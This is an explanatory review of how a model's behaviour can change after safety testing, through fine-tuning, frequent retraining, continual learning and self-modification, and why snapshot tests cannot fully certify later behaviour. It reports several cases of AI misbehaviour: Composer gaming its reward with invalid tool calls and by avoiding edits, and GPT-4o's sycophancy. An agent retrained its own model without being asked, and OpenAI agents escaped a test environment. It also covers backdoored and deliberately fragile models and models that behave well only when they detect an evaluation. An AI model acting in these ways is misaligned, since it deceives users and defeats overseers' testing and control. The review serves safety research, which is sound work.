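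Qi, Zeng and colleagues published the best-known early measurement in 2024, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. In a deliberate attack, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful answers, at a cost of less than 20 US cents, and its share of harmful responses rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. More surprisingly, training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised the share from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

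Nothing in Alpaca recommends harm, but nearly every example shows an assistant doing what someone asked, as the agents' memories of completed tasks did.

The same group later offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that opens with "I can't help" will go on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure" will usually go on to help, so fine-tuning can undo a refusal by changing only those opening words. In their tests, Llama-2 complied with 1.5 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning. This rose to about 23 per cent after training on summaries of conversations and about 15 per cent after training on database queries, but only about 3 per cent after training on school maths problems. When they penalised changes to the opening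 words during fine-tuning, all three figures stayed close to 3 per cent or below, and the model still gained most of the benefit of the new training.

The maths result shows that not every update ruins safety training. The amount of damage depends on the data and the training settings. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found more damage with larger learning rates and smaller batches of examples. They also tried mixing safety examples into the new data, a method long used in research on forgetting, where it is called replay. This helped but did not fully restore the original refusal rate.

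All these experiments used one round of fine-tuning on models that are now old. They show that fine-tuning on harmless data can change behaviour that was tested, but the percentages are a poor guide to a current model whose developer knows about this effect and may have tried to prevent it.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can erode behaviour that earlier training put there, and it can also produce harmful behaviour that nobody trained. Betley and colleagues demonstrated the second effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises. In each, a user asked for ordinary help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The data contained no opinions, and no advice except about code.

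The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to cure boredom. On eight questions that they selected for close study, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some recommended dangerous actions, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such an answer to these questions. On a broader set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The lower figure is probably the better one to compare with ordinary use, though neither set is a sample of real conversations.

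Two control models stayed normal. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same kind of insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the security hole for a computer security class. The insecure code therefore cannot be the whole cause. The effect seems to depend on the assistant deceiving someone who trusted it, with the model generalising from deceiving people in code to being the sort of assistant that would deceive them elsewhere.

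In a further experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present, but in fewer than one case in a thousand when it was absent, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have passed the model.

Emergent misalignment is also fairly easy to reverse, at least in the laboratory. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. It is less clear how to prevent it. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified a small set of internal features that contributed most to the misalignment and restrained them during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell considerably but returned when fine-tuning went on long enough, apparently through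 features they had not restrained.

### Reverting to earlier behaviour

Training does not always change a model's behaviour easily, and some models return towards their earlier behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues trained models to behave in a chosen way, such as answering safely, and then fine-tuned them on data that encouraged the opposite. The chosen behaviour declined quickly at first, then much more slowly once a model was close to how it had behaved before being trained that way. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those that had seen more pre-training data.

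Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, by analogy with a spring. They explain that pre-training uses vastly more text than safety training, so a small amount of further training disturbs the safety behaviour much more than it disturbs what the model learned earlier. This could be a problem for developers who want refusals to last. It also suggests that an update seldom produces completely new behaviour. If this explanation is right, a tester could learn something about how an updated model may behave by testing the version saved before safety training. Developers normally have that version, but outsiders often can't get access to it.

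### When a developer ships a new version

A new release is the most familiar way for weights to change. It also causes the fewest problems for the invariance assumption, because the developer knows that the model is different and can test it again. A retested model can still behave in ways its developer did not expect, as GPT-4o did.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that reached all ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025, the latest of several since the model's launch the previous May. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them. This update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was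 that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of quality and user approval. An honest answer scores 10 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 8 and 9. The honest answer gets the higher reward as long as approval has a weight of less than a third. If that weight starts at 10 per cent and each of two changes adds 15 percentage points, either change alone raises it to 25 per cent, and the honest answer still gets the higher reward. Both together raise it to 40 per cent. The flattering answer then gets 8.4 and the honest one 8.0, so training favours flattery from then on.

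OpenAI had tested the combined model, and the results looked good in both automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The user trial was flawed because it partly measured whether people liked the answers, which is what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well on both the trial and the reward.

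Two days after the release was complete, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation). It then returned users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI missed the problem because of the questions it chose for its tests, and a test of the new snapshot with different questions could have caught it.

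OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. When investigators compared outputs for the same task, the reward meant to encourage the personality scored those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2 per cent of datasets.

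The developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI also found that model-written answers mentioning the creatures had entered the data for later fine-tuning, which taught the habit again.

This evidence is observational, because OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the reward, and some of the parallel rise could come from the recycled data. Either way, the habit reached users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality, and it continued after OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress the mentions.

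The goblin case is informative partly because mentioning goblins is harmless. The word is also easy to count, so investigators could track it across conditions and model generations. A slight increase in a model's willingness to overlook a user's mistake could spread the same way, but a word search would not detect it.

### When a company retrains on what users do

Cursor's updates to its Composer model differ from an ordinary release mainly in their speed and the source of their training data. The company had earlier used the same approach for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new Tab checkpoint and collect data for the next step. One resulting version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them.

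Jackson and colleagues report similarly modest gains for Composer 1.5. Users kept the model's edits more often (up 2.28 per cent) and sent fewer dissatisfied messages (down 3.13 per cent). The team trains on interactions with real users because simulated programmers never behave quite like real ones. They retrain quickly because the method works best when the data come from the same checkpoint they are about to update.

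They also describe two cases in which Composer learned to exploit a loophole in its training. Composer calls tools to do things such as read files, and the company at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was not penalised for discarded examples. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of edits. Composer could not lose reward for code it did not write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing started to fall sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

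They argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with than a simulation does, because people who need working code will object to a trick. This is convincing for broken tool calls but much less so for faults that users can't see. A programmer may be pleased with code that runs but contains a security hole, and the edit will then stay in the project and count as a success. Similarly, some ChatGPT users liked the sycophantic model and did not object to it.

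Frequent updates can hide a gradual change in behaviour even when every release is tested. Suppose each update lowered the rate at which a model refuses malicious requests by 0.2 percentage points. With a refusal rate near 95 per cent, a test of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it would not detect the loss from one update. With an update every five hours, the loss would reach 6.6 points after a week's 33 updates. Testers would see it clearly if they compared the model with last month's checkpoint instead of one from the same morning.

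Jackson and colleagues are also exploring model versions for particular organisations. Two companies would then use different weights on the same day, and test results for one version would not automatically apply to the other.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor built Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer, from the open weights of Kimi 2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its agent. This conventional sequence ends before release, but a company can still add live retraining afterwards, so the example does not show how common live retraining has become.

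### When the model learns in its weights during use

In both of those cases people run the training. Several research groups want the model to do some of this work itself, so that what it learns in use is stored in its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data and training instructions. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a design from Google meant to reduce catastrophic forgetting by treating a model as a set of nested learning problems.

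The sleep framework from Behrouz and colleagues builds on both. The network contains blocks of weights that change at different speeds. While the model is "awake", the fast blocks learn new material. During "sleep", the system unlocks some unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the fast block has learned. It then clears the space in the fast block for reuse. Because the new knowledge is stored in previously unused weights, it interferes less with the old.

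In a second phase, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about the new material. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each of the selected texts and rewards the model for those that improve the copy's performance. After learning from single passages, the best version answered 48.9 per cent of questions about them from memory, compared with 31.9 per cent before learning and 46.7 per cent for SEAL. Without dreaming, it answered 35.7 per cent.

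The researchers used small models, of up to eight billion weights, and one of the main results (80 per cent on abstract puzzles) is based on eight held-out tasks. The reward rule matters more for safety. A dream gets a 1 if it improves performance on the task and a 0 otherwise, so a dream that improved the answers and weakened refusals would still get a 1. A developer could add a safety test to the rule, but the model could still lose any safe behaviour that the test didn't measure well.

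*Self-rewriting* is a more direct method, in which a model edits its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights and its marked answers to maths problems. The software blocked gradients, so the model had to choose each change by reasoning, write code to make it, and compare the edited version with the original on practice problems. Over eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, and the model ran out of space before finishing an answer less often.

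In that case, updating the weights clearly helped. The result does not show what happens when such changes accumulate, because every session began from the original weights and each accepted edit replaced the previous one. Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 9B version added random noise to its weights and submitted an edit even though its own tests had failed, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

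Another experiment in the same work measured side effects unusually cleanly. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27B model with noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5 per cent to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and limited its extreme values. It also wrongly identified other layers as damaged and applied the same limit to 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy scored 33.0 per cent. When the researchers kept only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy scored 55.0 per cent. The unnecessary changes had therefore lowered accuracy by 22 points, although all the changes together altered only 0.013 per cent of the weights in the 20 matrices.

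The model in that study edited itself because researchers asked it to. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 paper from the security company Irregular, describes an agent that edited itself without being asked. Irregular used one open model to run both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language invented for the experiment, and got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries.

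The agent identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, although nobody had mentioned training. The new version then ran the application and every later copy of the agent. Irregular also showed that a model updated in this way could absorb sensitive information and repeat it without access to the source, and that an update could remove a refusal the model had learned.

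Updating the model was much easier here than it would be in most companies, because the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means to deploy a replacement. When Irregular provided an obvious way to fix the application itself, agents were less likely to retrain the model, and even capable agents did not reliably complete the whole update. The demonstration therefore shows that an ordinary repair can lead to new weights, but gives little indication of how often it would. Because the user had ordered only a repair, the case falls between continual learning and user-ordered fine-tuning, which Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude from continual learning.

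These kinds of update have reached the public to very different degrees.

| How the weights change | Examples | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a new version | GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 | Standard practice in public products |
| A company retrains often on user data | Cursor's Tab and Composer | Used in public products, with tests before each Composer release |
| The model learns in its weights during use | Sleep framework, self-rewriting | Research experiments |
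| An agent retrains the model it runs on | Irregular's coding agent | Controlled experiment, using an openly available model |

In June 2026, Behrouz and colleagues still described language models as largely static after deployment, and Fan and colleagues made the same point in November. But anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, so downloaded copies can change even if the developer keeps its own weights fixed.

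### The argument from moving last

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that continual learning could remove what it calls the last-mover advantage of safety measures. At present, a developer trains a model for ability, trains it to behave well, tests the result and then fixes the weights, so no later training can undo the safety work. If the model keeps learning on the job, it is trained further after the safety work, and this training rewards success at whatever task the model has been given. The essay credits an earlier version of this worry to Samuel Knoche, whose *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argued that much technical alignment research assumes frozen weights.

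The essay compares this with what happens to people at work. Employees paid by billable hours may become less honest about how they spend their time, and negotiators may grow more manipulative, because their jobs reward such behaviour even though nobody trains them to be dishonest.

If a model's weights kept changing after release, we would learn less from pre-release tests about how it behaves in use. Removing dangerous material from the pre-training data would offer less protection, because the model could learn it later, and an attacker could supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time. The separate monitors that some developers use to check a model's outputs would also become less reliable if the model could learn from their results how to get past them.

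There is good evidence that later training can override earlier safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this deliberately with ten examples, and training on Alpaca did it partially by accident. But the effect varies, as the maths problems and Betley's two control models show. The essay's argument holds only if on-the-job training contains the wrong sort of lesson, which will be true of only some jobs. Composer's loopholes suggest that such lessons are common enough for a company to need someone watching for them.

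The order of training also matters less than the phrase "last mover" implies. In the experiments on elasticity, pre-training came first but still influenced the model's behaviour, because there was so much more of it. A small amount of safety training at the end can be overridden by the training before it, as well as by any training added later. Coming last did not protect GPT-4o either, because its sycophancy arose during post-training itself, the stage that is supposed to make the model behave well.

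A developer that controls the updates can also go back to being the last to shape the model's behaviour. The essay suggests a short round of character training before each redeployment, much as Cursor runs its tests. This is plausible because emergent misalignment has been reversed with a few hundred examples, and training that quick would also let a developer correct a fault soon after users met it. The developer would still have to know what to correct. Extra training on refusals, for example, would not have done much about goblins. The remedy is also unavailable when the weights change continuously on a customer's own machine, because there is no redeployment.

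Another reply is that nobody will need to take the risk of updating weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, by HunterJay, argues that context and stored notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The LessWrong essay calls this plausible for most office work and predicts that companies will avoid releasing models whose weights can change without limit. It also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks that inventing new fields would require changing the weights, because no context window could hold centuries of new ideas. Harrington (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compares methods to find where each succeeds and fails, which is a better way to settle the question than argument. If weight updates prove much more capable, competition could push cautious companies to adopt them, especially once open models offer them too.

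Much therefore depends on whether developers can limit the changes. The essay calls updates bounded if they cannot move a model arbitrarily far from the version testers examined, and describes bounded updates as much safer. Limiting how much the weights change would not reliably limit how much behaviour changes. Noise in eight rows of one matrix destroyed a 27-billion-weight model's ability to solve maths problems, while a uniform change to every layer of one type improved it. The limit would have to apply to behaviour, so someone would have to choose which behaviours to measure.

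Keeping old snapshots provides a firmer guarantee. However far a model has drifted, its developer can restore exactly the network that passed testing by reloading its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Like erasing notes, this also discards useful learning, so the owner of a model that had learned from its users for months would have a strong reason to delay. Restoring the weights doesn't remove the model's past outputs. If some of these have already gone into its successor's training data, as the goblins did, the successor can learn the habit from them.

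## What tests of a snapshot can and cannot prove about later behaviour

A developer can reload an old snapshot if an update goes wrong, but would rather know beforehand whether a model that passed its safety tests will still pass them after the next update. Testing the model on more prompts cannot show this, because two models can give the same answer to every possible prompt and still change very differently after the same training step.

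### Two models with identical answers

The effect already appears in a network with two weights, where the input x is multiplied first by w1 and then by w2:

f(x) = w2 · w1 · x

In a "balanced" model, both weights are 1. In a "lopsided" model, w1 is 10 and w2 is 0.1. The slope of the function is the product of the weights, which is 1 in both cases, so each model returns whatever number it receives, and we could not tell them apart by their outputs however many inputs we tested.

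A developer now trains both models on one example, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 0.9. The loss is again half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. Both models output 1, which is 0.1 too high. The rule lowers each weight by the step size times the error times the other weight, because the other weight determines how much changing this one affects the output.

| | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
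|---|---|---|
| w1 and w2 before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Slope before | 1 | 1 |
| Reduction in w1 and w2 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.001 and 0.1 |
| w1 and w2 after the step | 0.99 and 0.99 | 9.999 and 0 |
| Slope after | 0.980 | 0 |

The balanced model has moved slightly towards the right answer. The lopsided model now answers 0 to everything. If η is the step size and e is the error, the new slope for any pair of weights whose product is 1 is

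1 − ηe(w1² + w2²) + η²e²

The sum w1² + w2² is 2 for the balanced model and 100.01 for the lopsided one. This sum does not affect any answer before the update, but it largely determines what the update does.

The lopsided model fails because it learns fast and a step size of 0.1 is too large for it. With a step size of 0.01, its slope would have fallen to 0.900, the right answer, while the balanced model's would have reached only 0.998. A tester therefore needs to know how the developer will train a model to judge whether it is fragile.

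### The hair-trigger theorems

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that the same thing can happen in much larger networks. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a prompt x and an answer y that the model must not give, such as a question about making a bomb and a set of working instructions. A model with weights θ is aligned, in their sense, if

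f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O.

One training step on a dataset V then changes the weights to

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The model's alignment survives the update if the new model, f_θ⁺, also avoids every pair in O. The formal definition requires this for every possible step size, which is stricter than anyone needs. If 0 were a forbidden answer to the input 1, even the balanced model would fail, because a step of size 10 would reduce both its weights to 0. The proof itself uses one fixed step size, and read that way the result is more useful.

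Their first theorem has two parts. In symbols, the first part is

f_θ avoids O ⇏ f_θ⁺ avoids O

or, in words, a model that is aligned now need not be aligned after the update. According to the second part, no test based only on inputs and outputs can certify that alignment will survive, even with unlimited prompts. If f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every x, any such test must give both models the same result, although one may survive the update and the other may not. Both parts hold for any choice of O and V that isn't empty, so the update can be harmless and have nothing to do with the forbidden answers.

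The proof works on the last two layers of a network, which compute W2·W1·x, where W1 and W2 are now tables of weights (matrices). Bakman and colleagues choose an invertible matrix A and replace W1 with A⁻¹W1 and W2 with W2A. The two changes cancel:

W2A · A⁻¹W1 = W2W1

so every answer stays the same. The lopsided model is the balanced one with A equal to 0.1. But the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other, so A does affect the result of a training step. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose A so that one step makes the network give a particular forbidden answer to a particular prompt.

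They need at least two hidden units (the values passed from one layer to the next) to do this for any answer, and the two-weight network has only one. When the product of its weights is 1, the sum of their squares can be any number from 2 upwards, so the training step in the example could lower the slope to anything below 0.980 but could never raise it. With two hidden units, a suitable A can raise or lower the answer.

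The theorem also requires the model to make some error on the update examples, because otherwise the gradient is zero and nothing changes. The forbidden prompt must share something with those examples in the network's internal representation. The proof replaces the original network with a simpler one that closely approximates it, and trains only the last two layers. These conditions are reasonable for a theorem about what is possible, but they leave open how often it happens.

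The second theorem concerns how much misbehaviour a model can hide. Let H(f_θ) be the number of forbidden pairs that the model produces, which is zero before the update. Bakman and colleagues prove that the number after the update, H(f_θ⁺), has no upper limit in general and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units. Their construction needs slightly more than m hidden units to hide m forbidden answers, so it can hide only a limited number in a network of fixed size, but large language models have room for a great many.

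### A model built to fail after one update

To test whether real language models can behave like this, Bakman and colleagues built deliberately fragile variants of two small open models. They measured the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that the models answered safely, as judged by another model. The table gives this share for Llama-3.2-3B after a single training step on different kinds of harmless data.

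| Data used for the update | Ordinary model | Deliberately fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| The everyday instructions used in building the fragile model | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Other instructions from the same collection (Alpaca) | 0.973 | 0.094 |
| Instructions from another collection (Dolly) | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.975 | 0.923 |

Before the update, a tester would have passed both models. One training step on everyday instructions then removed nearly all of the fragile model's refusals but barely changed the ordinary model. Further harmless training did not restore the refusals. After 200 steps, the fragile model's score was only 0.185 on the original instructions and 0.317 on others from Alpaca.

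Updates also changed behaviours other than refusal. A variant built to become dishonest answered 54.9 per cent of trivia questions correctly before the update and 6.2 per cent afterwards. Another began to reveal facts about invented people that it had previously withheld completely. In a separate experiment, the researchers hid random sequences in a model that reproduced them only after an update. The number of sequences they could hide rose roughly in line with the number of trainable weights, as the second theorem predicts.

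An update on maths problems left the fragile model at 0.923, so a tester who had tried only that update would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust. The trigger therefore doesn't respond to every update, at least not in a single step.

The two versions of Llama scored 0.954 and 0.975 before the update, so they were not an exact match like the models in the theorem. Bakman and colleagues accept that a sufficiently thorough test might distinguish them, but reply that someone building such a model could make it pass any fixed benchmark. Their fragile model also passed AdvBench without having trained on it, so ordinary new prompts might not have exposed it either.

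They do not claim that this extreme fragility arises in normal training, and their controls showed no sign of it. At this step size, the largest fall in an ordinary model's AdvBench score was from 0.852 to 0.786, for Mistral-7B after one step on maths problems. That is a noticeable change for a single step, but far smaller than the fall in the fragile variants. Longer fine-tuning can also weaken ordinary models' refusals, as the earlier experiments with Alpaca showed, though usually much less.

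### What the theorem implies for ordinary models

The theorem rules out a guarantee from testing, but it does not make ordinary models more likely to be fragile. Suppose a company buying a model thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has received a fragile twin of a sound one. If the twins answer every prompt identically, a perfect test score leaves that chance unchanged. To be confident that the model will survive an update, the company needs other evidence, such as knowledge of who trained it and how.

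Ordinary training should avoid the lopsided solution in the two-weight network, because each small step changes w1² and w2² by almost the same amount and so barely changes the difference between them. A network that starts with two small weights will therefore end with two of similar size. The squares of the lopsided model's weights differ by almost 100, so it must have started out lopsided, or someone must have rearranged it later. Language models have many more layers and a more complicated training process, so this argument doesn't directly apply to them, but it illustrates why the existence of a fragile solution is weak evidence that training will find it.

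The danger is greater when someone has a motive to build a fragile model. A company that downloads open weights from an unknown source and then trains them on its own documents can't rely on the model's benchmark scores. A developer updating a model it trained itself has less reason to suspect a hidden trigger, but the update can still have ordinary side effects that the old scores don't measure.

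### What access to the weights adds

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the three levels of access that outside evaluators usually distinguish. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information or the ability to fine-tune the model, and white-box access covers all of the model's internal workings.

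The hair-trigger theorem applies to a tester who sees only the outputs of the unchanged model. It doesn't apply to someone who can copy the model, apply the update and test the copy. This tester doesn't need to understand the weights. In the two-weight example, running the training step and sending a single input would distinguish the two models, since one would output 0.980 and the other 0. A developer's fine-tuning service could in principle let outsiders run the same test without giving them the weights.

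A trial update provides evidence only about similar updates, as the maths result shows. If the developer knows which update it will apply, it can apply it to a copy and test that copy before release. If the update depends on what future users do, the tester has to sample from the possible updates. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's likely updates would ruin the model's refusals. A tester would need 59 trial updates, drawn in the same way as the real ones, for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harmful update. The tester would also need to run enough prompts after each update to detect the damage, so this takes much more work than testing one snapshot.

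OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss, an open model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it again. It still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The test addressed the worst that a hostile user might achieve with more training. It did not measure whether a harmless update would weaken refusals, which would require different trial updates.

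A developer that openly releases a model's weights can't test every version other people make from them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that developers consider a distribution of later variants instead of a single deployed system, and that auditors have full access to the weights.

Changing a model's weights can also help testers estimate how the unaltered model could behave. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that the worst behaviour found with prompts is only a lower bound on what other prompts could produce. In their experiments, attacks that altered the model helped to predict how well new prompt-based attacks would work, and some gave conservative estimates. They compare using such estimates to designing a building to carry several times its expected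 load.

A tester could also look for signs of fragility in the weights or internal activity before any update, which would take less work. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that two-layer linear networks able to withstand random noise in their weights have less freedom in how they represent a task internally. The two-weight example suggests why noise might be a useful test. The sum w1² + w2² also determines how much a little noise in the weights disturbs the answers, and the lopsided model is about seven times as sensitive as the balanced one. A tester could detect this difference without knowing what the update will be.

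For language models, the evidence is still thin. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculated a fragility score by comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests with that of the version saved before safety training. The study examined 21 models but fine-tuned only seven. Of the fine-tuned models that were safe to begin with, the one with the lowest score also complied with the fewest harmful requests after training on the largest set of harmless examples. With at most seven models in the comparison, that match would happen by chance at least one time in seven. The score could help testers decide which models to examine first, but it can't yet replace a trial update.

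Extra access helps some audits more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied the access each had. Extra data and computing power helped more than extra access when the task was to measure a model's bias between two groups, but access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting a developer passing off the answer to one query as the answer to another. None of the tasks involved updating a model, so the results do not show how much access a tester needs to predict an update's effect.

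Developers have full access to their own models, so the lack of access affects outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported in January that outside access beyond the black-box level was "currently highly limited". Goyal and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but they could not query the main model involved or retrain a copy.

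### What the unverifiability theorems prove

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI system as safe, or determine in advance whether it will remain safe after it modifies itself. If this applied to real products, even full access to their weights would not make either possible.

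His systems are Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain in plain terms in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. The theorem is that if a yes-or-no question about what programs do has different answers for different programs, no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

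The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this question in every case. Suppose a program first runs an arbitrary computation and then behaves safely. If the computation never finishes, the program never answers, which counts here as failing the safety requirement. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a program was safe could therefore also tell whether any computation finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

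Gumbau Mezquita extends this to systems that change. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program x into its modified version, Φ(x). He considers the set of programs whose safety status stays the same:

{x : x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe}

He proves that no algorithm can decide which programs belong to this set if Φ meets certain conditions, including that it makes at least one safe program unsafe. Rice's theorem applies again because keeping the same status is a yes-or-no property of what a program does.

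His own example contradicts his next conclusion, that even when we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next modification. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the modification removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The modification therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now can predict that it will be unsafe afterwards. It is hard to find out whether the program is safe before the modification.

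The conclusion is true for some other modifications. Suppose a program counts as safe if it eventually answers the input 0, and the modification makes it treat 0 as it previously treated 1. The modified program is then safe only if the original eventually answers 1. Knowing that the original answers 0 does not help us determine this, and no algorithm can determine it for every program. Whether self-modification makes future safety undecidable therefore depends on the type of modification.

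Even the sound parts of the argument concern arbitrary programs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes, but we can easily prove that a program that counts from one to ten does. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that alignment can be guaranteed, but notes that such theorems describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

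Real networks are also finite. If a network always finishes running and its input has a fixed length of L bits, a tester could in principle check all 2^L inputs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system is decidable in this sense. He objects that a self-modifying system might become any one of infinitely many finite systems, and that no algorithm can check them all. This matters for a guarantee covering every possible future, but a company that has just updated a particular network on computers of known size needs to check only that network.

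A complete check is still not possible in practice. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked whether an algorithm can determine if some input makes a given transformer produce a certain output. For some idealised transformers, the problem is undecidable. It becomes decidable if the input length is limited or the network calculates with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, but the time required can grow very rapidly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of only 20 tokens.

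### Why finite tests still carry information

Testers therefore have to rely on samples. In another theorem, Gumbau Mezquita takes any scheme that examines a finite set of inputs at each stage and constructs a sequence of systems that passes every test but is unsafe at every stage. Each system behaves well on the inputs the scheme will examine and badly on all others.

This works only because the list of test inputs is known in advance. If the tester waits until the system is fixed and then draws new prompts at random from real use, this system will almost certainly fail on the first one. A system that misbehaves on only one prompt in a hundred is harder to catch, but Kaur's 299 prompts would still expose it 95 per cent of the time. Under the theorem, a system is unsafe if it gives a single bad answer to any input. A sample can't rule out one bad answer among 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, but it can show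 that bad answers are rare in ordinary use, which is often what a developer needs to know. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that whether a particular system ever fails this way is an empirical question.

Random prompts are less useful if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model can do this, good behaviour in a finite test can't distinguish an aligned model from one that complies only when it detects an evaluation. He calls such tests "necessary but insufficient evidence". The fragile Llama did not need to recognise a test to pass it, because it gave safe answers both in and out of tests until someone updated it.

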